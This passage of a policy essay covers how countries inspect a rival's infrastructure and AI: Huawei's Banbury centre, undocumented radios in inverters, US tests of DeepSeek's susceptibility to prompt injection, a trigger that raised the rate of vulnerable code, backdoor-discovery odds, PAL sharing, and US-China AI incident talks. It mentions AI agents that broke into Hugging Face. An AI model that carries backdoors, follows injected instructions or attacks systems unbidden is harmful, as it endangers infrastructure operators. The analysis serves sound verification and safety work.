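Inspectors can visit plants now, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors can also check much of what keeps a plant safe without examining the model itself. They can see whether staff have manual controls, ask them to run a pump by hand, and check whether the AI can send commands into the plant or only receive data from it. Working manual controls and a receive-only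 connection limit how much harm a bad model can do, even if nobody can tell whether the model is bad.

The number of visits limits what inspectors can conclude, for the same statistical reason as in the trials. If 5 per cent of a country's plants break the rules and inspectors choose plants at random, they need to visit 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. With New START's 18 visits a year, their chance would be about 60 per cent. If only one plant in 1,000 breaks the rules, they need to visit 950 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random visits can therefore detect a widespread practice but will usually miss a single dangerous site.

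Baker and colleagues would add interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These measures need little new technology, and an engineer who has worked at a plant for years may know about problems that an inspector would miss in a one-day visit. They are less useful when few people know about a violation or when those people are loyal to the government responsible, and a secret backdoor might need only a handful of accomplices.

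Incident reports would provide evidence from real use, which avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, and an operator can describe what happened without handing over its model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals agree on what counts as an AI incident and which details to share, since existing public databases rely on news articles and miss incidents that never become public. They consider such shared protocols one of the less risky areas for rivals to cooperate on, because the work mostly codifies what both already know.

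The operator of an AI system decides which failures to report, and the Soviet government said nothing about Chernobyl until Sweden asked. Honest reports can mislead too. A country that reports 20 failures in its water systems may have worse systems than one that reports two, or it may use AI ten times as often, or look for failures more carefully. To compare the two, the country leading in AI would need to know how often each system had acted and how many failures each operator had missed. It would learn more from a serious incident whose effects crossed its own border, because it could then measure some of the damage itself.

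## Inspecting equipment and AI supplied by a rival

Many countries run parts of their infrastructure on equipment made by a rival. Unlike inspectors of a foreign power plant, a buyer can take the equipment apart in its own laboratory. But the manufacturer knows the design better and can often change the software after the sale.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Britain has made the most thorough public attempt to inspect a rival's equipment. By 2010 the Chinese company Huawei was an important supplier to British telecoms networks. That November it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to direct its work and chose which products it examined. HCSEC's staff needed the same security clearance as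 intelligence officers, and auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. From 2014 an oversight board reported to the national security adviser. A British official chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

The staff could read Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers had written. They also tested the equipment on copies of the operators' networks. When they found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw endangered the whole country, they could withhold the details from Huawei until the operators had protected themselves, as they did in 2019.

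An inspector can learn about a phone mast from source code only if the mast's software was built from that code. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, which a machine can run. Huawei compiled its software in China and shipped the binaries to Britain. To check them, HCSEC had to compile the same source code itself and show that the results matched Huawei's binaries, apart from differences it could explain. The oversight board called such a match "binary equivalence".

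The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* explains why it was so hard to confirm that the code HCSEC staff had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei compiled its products on computers that still held remnants of earlier projects, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source code. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. Huawei offered four products for a trial and produced a repeatable build of one, but no British operator could install that version. More than eight years after HCSEC opened, the board still could not be confident that the code matched.

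HCSEC later made progress, verifying eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). But each match was a special project, and the number of Huawei versions kept growing. Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and HCSEC staff had to analyse each one separately. Even a perfect match shows only that a binary came from the given source code, and any flaw in that code will be in the binary too.

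### What the inspectors found

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, weak encryption, and memory errors in parts of the software that outsiders could reach. In 2019 its staff found flaws in broadband equipment so serious that operators had to take extraordinary measures. Huawei fixed those flaws but introduced another major one while doing so.

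In 2016 the oversight board told the government that the arrangement sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. From 2018 it gave only "limited assurance", because it doubted that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Even that assurance depended on HCSEC knowing Huawei's defects well. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that Huawei fixed every vulnerability that HCSEC had reported in 2020, but finds no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

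The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. HCSEC had found poor engineering and no proven state backdoor, but it could not rule one out because its staff could not yet match most of the code they read to the installed products. Huawei (2019) wrongly said that the board's 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. Chinese intelligence could also exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. The reports don't show how Huawei compared with its competitors, because Britain had no similar centre for Ericsson or Nokia.

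### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided that it could manage the risk by keeping Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limiting the company to 35 per cent of the equipment that connects phones to the network. Six months later, after the United States changed its sanctions, the government banned Huawei from 5G altogether, although HCSEC had not found a backdoor in the meantime.

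On 15 May 2020 the US government barred manufacturers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs unless they had a licence. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or learn to make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. HCSEC would then have to inspect hastily redesigned equipment, perhaps built with tools nobody had tested. The NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in such equipment.

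The sanctions also stopped the inspections from working properly. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on the American sanctions list, so Huawei could not send HCSEC the affected equipment and designs. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC into a separate company that was not on the list.

On 14 July 2020, the UK government announced in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* that operators could not buy Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers gave broadband operators longer, because a sudden ban could have left those operators dependent on a single supplier. Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the 2020 restrictions would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

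Politics also played a part. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) described the ban as giving in to pressure from Washington and many Conservative members of Parliament. RUSI's *The UK’s New Way on Huawei* put more weight on Huawei's ability to function as a supplier, and on a sense that the United States would tighten its sanctions again if Huawei found a way round them. The two explanations are compatible, since American pressure had created the technical problem.

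In January 2026, *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the removal was still under way and taking longer than expected. Britain has therefore depended for years on equipment it had already decided not to trust.

### Radios in solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a power grid uses. Manufacturers normally connect inverters to the internet to update and repair them remotely, and utilities use firewalls to block direct communication with China. In May 2025, Reuters reported in *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* that American experts had found communication devices in Chinese inverters that were not listed in the product documents. It also reported that similar devices, including cellular radios, had been found in batteries. A radio with its own mobile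 connection could bypass a utility's firewall.

The experts found the devices by dismantling equipment that connects to the grid. Dismantling an inverter can prove that it contains a radio, but not why. The manufacturer might have installed the radio for spying or sabotage, or for remote maintenance that it failed to document. It might also have bought a standard circuit board that already had one. To find out more, investigators would have to study the radio's software, who it communicates with, and whether it can switch off the inverter.

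None of this evidence is public. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called the report "short on fact and long on innuendo".

A manufacturer can disable equipment without a hidden radio if customers already let it control that equipment remotely. In November 2024, during a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and its American partner Sol-Ark, some inverters in the United States and elsewhere stopped working after commands from China. Checking those inverters for secret devices would not have kept their owners from losing power, because the inverters contained none.

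DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reports that a few Chinese manufacturers have supplied equipment for more than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity. Christoph Podewils, who represents European solar manufacturers, said that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough for major disruption. That is less than 5 per cent of the Chinese-supplied capacity. The manufacturers he represents would gain from a ban on Chinese equipment, but his figure is plausible, because grid operators in continental Europe plan their fastest reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. The danger varies with the weather and the time of day, since switching off solar panels at night removes no power from the grid.

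In May 2026 the European Commission stopped certain EU funds from paying for Chinese inverters, although no one is known to have used them to shut down part of a European grid. Member states can still buy them with their own money, and the ones already installed can stay.

### Tests of Chinese AI models

Inspectors test an AI model mostly by giving it tasks and comparing its answers with those of other models, because it has no hidden radio to find and they cannot read its parameters the way they read source code. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

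The security results matter most for infrastructure. In CAISI's prompt injection tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

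These tests can show that one version of a model is easier to manipulate than another, but they cannot show that the developer intended this or that the model has no hidden behaviour. The results also call for caution because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology. CAISI's report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, other researchers can check the results by running the same models on their own computers. Their tests would not cover DeepSeek's website and app, where the company can change the model at any time.

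In November 2025 researchers at CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 by changing only a few words in a request. The model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time in ordinary cases, but 27 per cent of the time when they told it the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The researchers thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, rather than sabotage. Their method can detect a trigger without access to the training data, but only if the researchers think to test that trigger.

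Governments have published less about whether newer Chinese models are safe to install. The 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 described earlier mainly measured how capable the models were, including at cyberattacks. A model's skill at breaking into networks doesn't show whether it would be reliable as part of a hospital's own systems.

### Whether better AI will expose backdoors

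Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, argues in her July 2026 article *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* that models like Mythos Preview should change how governments judge foreign equipment. She starts with two common fears about Chinese products. One is that Beijing will have manufacturers install secret backdoors, and the other is that the manufacturers' knowledge of the design will help Beijing break in later.

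Eoyang thinks advanced models weaken both fears. Customers and researchers around the world will search the same products, so somebody will probably find and close a backdoor before its owner can use it. They will also learn enough about a product to reduce the manufacturer's advantage. A company that refuses to fix a flaw because its government wants to exploit it will lose its customers' trust. She therefore wants the United States to review Chinese products individually rather than ban them for being Chinese. She would also expect China to change its rules, which require companies to report flaws to the government first.

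Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, added two replies to the article. He doubts that a 2026 model could find everything a 2027 model might hide, and thinks the calculation may change if customers keep installing Chinese updates. He also points out that many of these bans protect American industry, and that a rival could threaten to cut off supplies even if its products were perfectly secure.

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much updates matter. If the chance that someone finds a backdoor is g each month, the chance that it stays hidden for t months is (1 − g)^t.

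| Chance of discovery each month | Still hidden if planted two years before use | Still hidden if sent in an update a week before use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 98% |
| 50% | Almost 0 | 85% |

Better models greatly reduce the value of a backdoor that has to stay hidden for years, as Eoyang expects, but they do much less against one that arrives in an update just before an attack. Customers could search each update before installing it, but that would also delay real security patches.

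Finding a weakness also has to lead to fixing it. Eoyang mentions the weakness in Dual_EC, the NSA's encryption standard, but Juniper's customers remained exposed to it for years after researchers had pointed it out. Models that read code may miss a circuit hidden in a chip or a behaviour hidden in another model's parameters.

The country with the best AI can inspect a rival's equipment with a stronger model than the rival had when it built the equipment, and can inspect it again whenever its own models improve. The rival has to inspect the leader's products with weaker tools. This is one of the clearer ways a lead in AI could make a country's own infrastructure safer, but the advantage lasts only as long as the lead, and it helps only if operators act on what the inspectors find.

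### China and Nvidia's H20

The American company Nvidia designed its H20 AI chip for China, limiting its performance to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chips. The regulator cited proposals in Congress to require location tracking in exported chips, and claims that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

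The regulator had asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents but published no test showing a backdoor. Documents could reveal features that Nvidia knew about, but they could not prove that a chip with billions of transistors contained nothing else. Engineers could take some chips apart, but they would learn little about the ones they had not opened. Chinese officials also had an economic motive, since they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and discouraged them from using the H20. In both their case against Nvidia and the American case against Chinese inverters, a plausible security fear coincides with a commercial interest, and little evidence is public.

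But China had reasons to be suspicious. Eight days before the summons, the White House had proposed exploring location verification for advanced chips, to keep them out of countries such as China. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing spying devices. For decades, the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Customers could open and examine the machines whenever they liked, and some grew suspicious, but many kept using them.

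The H20 dispute also creates a problem for the secure chips that researchers propose for verifying AI agreements. A chip that reports its location or the model it is running may look like a foreign government's surveillance device to the country that bought it.

### Allies that depend on American AI

The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan proposed exporting complete packages of American AI chips, models and applications to allies so that they would not turn to America's rivals. Allies have less reason to fear deliberate sabotage from the United States than from China, but they worry that Washington could cut off their access.

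In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and suspended Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. Two months later the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In June a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French permission, but said this had not happened.

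Inspection can't settle these worries, because even a perfectly secure service stops if its supplier withdraws it. A cloud-based AI model could stop working within minutes, while a phone mast might run for years without its manufacturer's help. An open-weight model would be a safer backup, but the strongest ones often come from China.

### Safety or leverage

The British case is good evidence that supplying important technology gives a country leverage. The United States used its control of the technology behind Huawei's chips to change the equipment in an ally's phone networks. It may also have become more secure, because its government and companies exchange sensitive information with Britain. But the sanctions disrupted the inspections that had exposed Huawei's flaws, and the NCSC warned that losing a supplier could make British networks less resilient.

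In the earlier spillover formula, supplying another country makes the leader safer only if it lowers that country's chance of an incident, q, and some of the damage would have reached the leader. A better American model for detecting faults in a neighbour's grid could do this. An American kill switch in the same grid would not lower q, and could raise it if a criminal found the switch. The switch might still deter an attack, but only if the United States were willing to use it and cause a blackout.

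Leverage also tends to weaken with use. After the American sanctions, Huawei put more effort into designing its own chips and software, and the H20 dispute gave Chinese companies another reason to buy them. Once a Chinese hospital or power company switches to Chinese chips, the United States can no longer threaten to cut off its supply, and American manufacturers can't fix flaws in its chips.

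## Sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals, and what it implies for AI

A leading country can also give safety technology to a rival without keeping control of it. This narrows the leader's advantage, but it can make the leader safer if much of the damage from the rival's accidents crosses the border. In the earlier spillover example, where half of the damage crossed the border, a careful leader had an expected loss of 0.06D and an advantage of 0.045D. If the leader helps the rival halve its chance of an incident, from 10 to 5 per cent, the leader's expected loss falls to 0.035D and its advantage to 0.02D. A government that wants to protect its own people should accept the smaller advantage, unless the help makes the rival more dangerous in some other way.

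The United States has faced this choice several times with nuclear technology. It helped some rivals and refused others.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A thief or a rebellious officer who has the weapon but not the code cannot set off a nuclear explosion.

American officials first wanted such locks to stop allies from using American nuclear weapons without permission. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, already had a design for an electromechanical lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons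 in NATO countries. Some commanders disliked the locks because a lost code or a fault could stop them from firing their weapons in a war. The Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

Suppose a lock on a nuclear weapon has a four-digit code and a thief can try one code every ten seconds. Trying all 10,000 codes takes about 28 hours. If the code has six digits and the weapon disables itself after five wrong attempts, the thief's chance of success is five in a million. Later permissive action links (PALs) limited the number of attempts in this way, and engineers built them deep into the warhead so that nobody could easily bypass them by rewiring the weapon.

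A permissive action link (PAL) protects against deliberate misuse, so it improves security more than safety. Other devices have to keep a bomb from exploding in a plane crash. A PAL would not have helped in the Soviet false alarm of 1983 either, because leaders who believed the alarm could have authorised a launch themselves.

In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, also described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. A lock on a Soviet missile protected Americans, who would have been the likely victims of an unauthorised launch. Moscow had no obvious reason to refuse such locks, since Soviet leaders could still use the missiles and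 their deterrent was not weakened. Moscow kept its own controls secret, so it is hard to say how much the American information changed them.

### Why Washington helped some rivals and not others

Thirty years later, when relations with China were much calmer than relations with the Soviet Union had been in 1962, China asked for information about PALs and the Clinton administration refused. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain this puzzle in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which compares American decisions about four countries.

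| Country and period | Technology | Earlier contact between experts | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Early, simple PALs | Some | Shared the basic design |
| China, 1990s | Advanced PALs | Little on weapons security | Did not share |
| Pakistan, around 2000 | Advanced PALs | Very little | Did not share |
| Russia, from the mid-1990s | Complex systems for securing warheads and nuclear material | Extensive | Shared |

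Ding's answer is that the technology itself matters. An engineer could explain an early PAL in a few pages without revealing anything important about the bomb. An advanced PAL is part of the warhead. A country that wants one has to work out where to put it in its own design, how to keep it reliable for decades, and how a skilled thief might get past it. Experts learn much of this through practice and never write it down. To pass it on, they need sustained contact with the other side's experts and enough trust to find out what they can discuss without giving away secrets.

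American and Russian scientists had that contact by the 1990s, having measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988 to develop ways of verifying a treaty. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which uses PALs as a precedent for AI, likewise concludes that a lack of earlier engagement hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it.

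Domestic politics is one alternative explanation, since a president who helps an enemy with its weapons can expect criticism at home. This fits China fairly well. A congressional committee accused Beijing in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs, and the two countries' weapons laboratories then largely stopped working together. But helping Moscow in 1962 must have carried at least as much risk of criticism. Domestic politics does not explain Pakistan well either. Pakistan was an American partner after the September 2001 attacks, and *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million to help it guard its nuclear weapons. The help included training and equipment such as night-vision goggles, but not PALs.

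Another explanation is proliferation risk, the danger that the help would improve or spread nuclear weapons. It explains the four decisions about as well as Ding's theory does. The Soviet Union and Russia already had advanced warheads and little to learn from American ones. Clinton's officials feared that an advanced PAL would teach China too much about American designs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power, so it bars the United States from helping Pakistan make nuclear weapons.

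Four cases cannot separate these explanations, partly because the explanations overlap. A complex lock reveals more about a warhead than a simple one, so the risk of proliferation rises with complexity. That risk falls when experts know each other well, because they are better at avoiding revealing secrets, but political hostility prevents the contact they need. Ding's theory adds that goodwill alone may not be enough, because two governments that decide during a crisis to share a complex safety technology may find that their experts need years to do it.

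The Chinese case also shows that contact between scientists has to cover the relevant subject, in this case warhead security. Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes a Chinese delegation's visit to Los Alamos in July 1978 and more visits the next year. Agnew, who had since left the laboratory, spoke at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1980. On a later trip he became the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, where he walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples. By the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been in contact for years, but most of the official visits had dealt with basic physics and energy, and few of the people involved had worked together on how to secure a warhead.

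### Civil nuclear power in China

Cooperation went much further on power stations. The United States was ahead of China in every area of nuclear technology when the two countries resumed scientific contact in the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission promoted cooperation on reactor safety and regulation, while American companies looked for business. Hecker credits collaboration with the United States for China's modern system of nuclear regulation. China is now building as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined, while the United States has lost much of its expertise in building reactors.

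The exchange eventually benefited the United States too. China bought the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse that can cool itself for three days after an accident without pumps or outside power. The first AP1000 began commercial operation in 2018 at Sanmen, south of Shanghai. The first in the United States followed in Georgia in 2023, so American engineers could study a Chinese plant before they ran their own. Yanliang Pan, who has worked with Hecker on this history, argues that steady scientific diplomacy benefited both countries.

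China has had no severe reactor accident. In a profile by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Ding says that China has a "remarkable safety record" in nuclear power and civil aviation, and often leads the world on measures of safety. He calls this puzzling. Outsiders might expect a country that grew so fast, with little press freedom and no independent courts, to have neglected safety.

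China's lack of a severe nuclear accident is only weak evidence that its reactors are safer than average. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, the world's nuclear power stations have had about one severe accident for every 4,000 years of reactor operation. China's reactors have run for roughly 700 years in total, so even if they were only as safe as the world average, they would have had about a five-in-six chance of avoiding a severe accident. Smaller problems, such as unplanned shutdowns, happen often enough to allow a better comparison, but they are weaker evidence of how a plant would cope with a disaster.

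Critics doubt that the record will last. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* claims that Chinese officials have put expansion ahead of safety and that regulators have been unable to keep up. It also attributes much of the industry's success to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology, which would mean that cooperation strengthened a competitor. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who took part in some of the exchanges he defends, argues that Americans overrate theft and underrate China's own ability to innovate. If he is right, refusing to cooperate might have slowed China's reactor development less than critics assume, while making the reactors less safe.

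Trade restrictions can also hinder safety. In June 2021 CNN reported that the French company Framatome had asked the United States for permission to use American technical help at the Taishan nuclear plant, near Hong Kong, where radioactive gas was building up in a reactor's cooling system. Framatome needed permission because the United States restricted exports to the plant's Chinese operator. Chinese officials said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and that there had been no leak to the environment. The operator shut the reactor down that July and restarted it a year later.

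China's experience with nuclear power suggests that a country can adopt a dangerous technology late and still match the leader on safety. But China bought designs that other countries had spent decades correcting, and it entrusted them to a few state-owned companies. A Chinese water utility that installs an AI model a few months after an American one has much less experience to draw on.

The two governments opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to the American non-profit NTI (2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a similar unofficial programme that Stanford University ran from 2014 to 2020, partly on the threat of nuclear terrorism. If Ding is right about unwritten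 knowledge, these meetings matter even without an agreement, because they keep the experts in touch.

### Which AI safety work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research the United States and China could share with the least risk. They consider four risks. Sharing could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

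| Area | Examples | A risk of sharing it | Relative difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Ways to prove claims about a model or data centre | A rival hides a flaw in the method and later uses it to fake compliance | Lower |
| Protocols | Common definitions of an incident; standards for protecting a model's weights | A country steers the standards to favour its own companies | Lower |
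| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | A rival tampers with it or uses it to build stronger models | Higher |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Testing methods show a rival how to get more out of its models | Higher |

Rivals could reduce the risk of sabotage in verification research by publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. They could also agree in advance on what each side may learn. The Open Skies Treaty did this for military observation flights by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

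Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers need such tricks to learn how dangerous a model could be, but anybody can use them to make a model more useful. The risk also depends on what is being tested. Rivals can compare how often their models give false or biased answers without revealing much, but a joint test of cyberattacks on power grids would be far more sensitive.

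Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk but do not try to measure the benefits, so the safest work to share may not be the most useful. For example, a shared definition of an incident would reveal almost nothing, but it would not by itself prevent a blackout.

RAND is more cautious about technical work because methods for making AI safer often also make it more capable. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave well, but the same method can train it to follow the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. A test of hacking ability can become training material for a hacking model. Research into how models work internally should help engineers check that they are safe, but it has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. These would be especially valuable to Chinese companies short of chips.

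RAND suggests starting with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where Americans could also learn something. All three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea.

Ding's finding exposes a weakness in this approach. Written protocols are easy to share because they contain little unwritten knowledge, but that knowledge may be what a hospital or power company most needs. A protocol can require operators to return to manual control when a model behaves strangely, but recognising strange behaviour early probably takes experience with that kind of model. RAND argues that conversations on less sensitive subjects would build relationships that deeper cooperation may need later, but conversations between officials do little to connect the engineers.

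AI researchers start with closer contacts than weapons scientists had. They publish many of their methods, and some work with colleagues in rival countries. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, but since 2017 more of the foreign co-authors have come from China than from any other country. These contacts are mainly between academics, and the engineers who run AI in American and Chinese control rooms have much less reason to meet.

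### Whether safer systems make a rival more dangerous

Safety technology can encourage people to take more risks, as seat belts and brakes can encourage them to drive faster. RAND fears that better safety methods could persuade Chinese officials to put AI into more critical or military systems before it is reliable enough. American officials similarly feared that firmer control over nuclear weapons would lead Pakistan's leaders to keep them closer to readiness for launch, which could raise the overall risk.

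PALs had some of this effect in the United States itself. Congress might have pressed to withdraw American nuclear weapons from allied bases if it had still thought they were poorly guarded. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse, but they also made it easier to leave thousands of weapons on those bases, where something could still go wrong.

For AI, the strength of this objection depends on what the rival would do without help. As in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, making a technology safer is most likely to backfire when the rival is still holding back from using it. China isn't holding back in most civilian fields. In August 2025 its government set a target of more than 70 per cent for the use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Helping a Chinese hospital test a model it will install anyway should make the hospital safer without adding many new uses. The objection is stronger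 for nuclear command, where both countries have so far been wary of AI and better safety methods could make them less cautious.

The effects of sharing also depend on the kind of help. A method that makes a model more reliable gives its owner a reason to rely on it more. Advice on keeping manual controls, or on limiting the commands a model can send to a pump, reduces the damage from a failure, gives the owner less reason to use AI elsewhere, and does little to strengthen a military rival.

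Supporters of sharing reply that China's researchers will discover most of these methods themselves. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. If Chinese researchers would find a method six months later anyway, sharing it gives away six months of advantage and gains six months of greater safety in China, so the reply does little to change the overall balance. The case for sharing is strongest when an accident in those months would do serious damage abroad and the method adds little to what the rival's AI can do.

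### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful, but human control offers little protection if the people in charge can't check a warning against separate evidence, as Petrov could in 1983.

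The next agreement followed a series of incidents with American AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. He kept chip export restrictions out of the talks. Five days later, after Xi met Donald Trump in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except for the dialogue's name. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue".

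Neither statement defines an incident. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

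The United States and the Soviet Union set a clearer threshold in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Such incidents are rare and hard to mistake for anything else. AI agents may probe foreign websites every day, so a low threshold would produce too many warnings for the serious ones to stand out, while a high threshold might delay serious warnings until after the damage was done.

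In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would involve evaluations, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share. The risk would be small if officials discussed only when to test and who should do it, but larger if they exchanged the tests themselves.

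A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details.

At the Shenzhen meeting, the two leaders also made a broader promise on military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called for ensuring that AI "remains under human control".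 Bessent's version doesn't define "major", so it might not cover an AI agent that quietly broke into a power company's network to prepare for a later attack.

Both governments are still competing while they talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

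An incident channel can work despite these differences, because each side wants to hear about an accident heading towards it. But the channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it, so Triolo thinks both countries first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Even such rules would not have produced a timely warning in July 2026, when OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it had ended.
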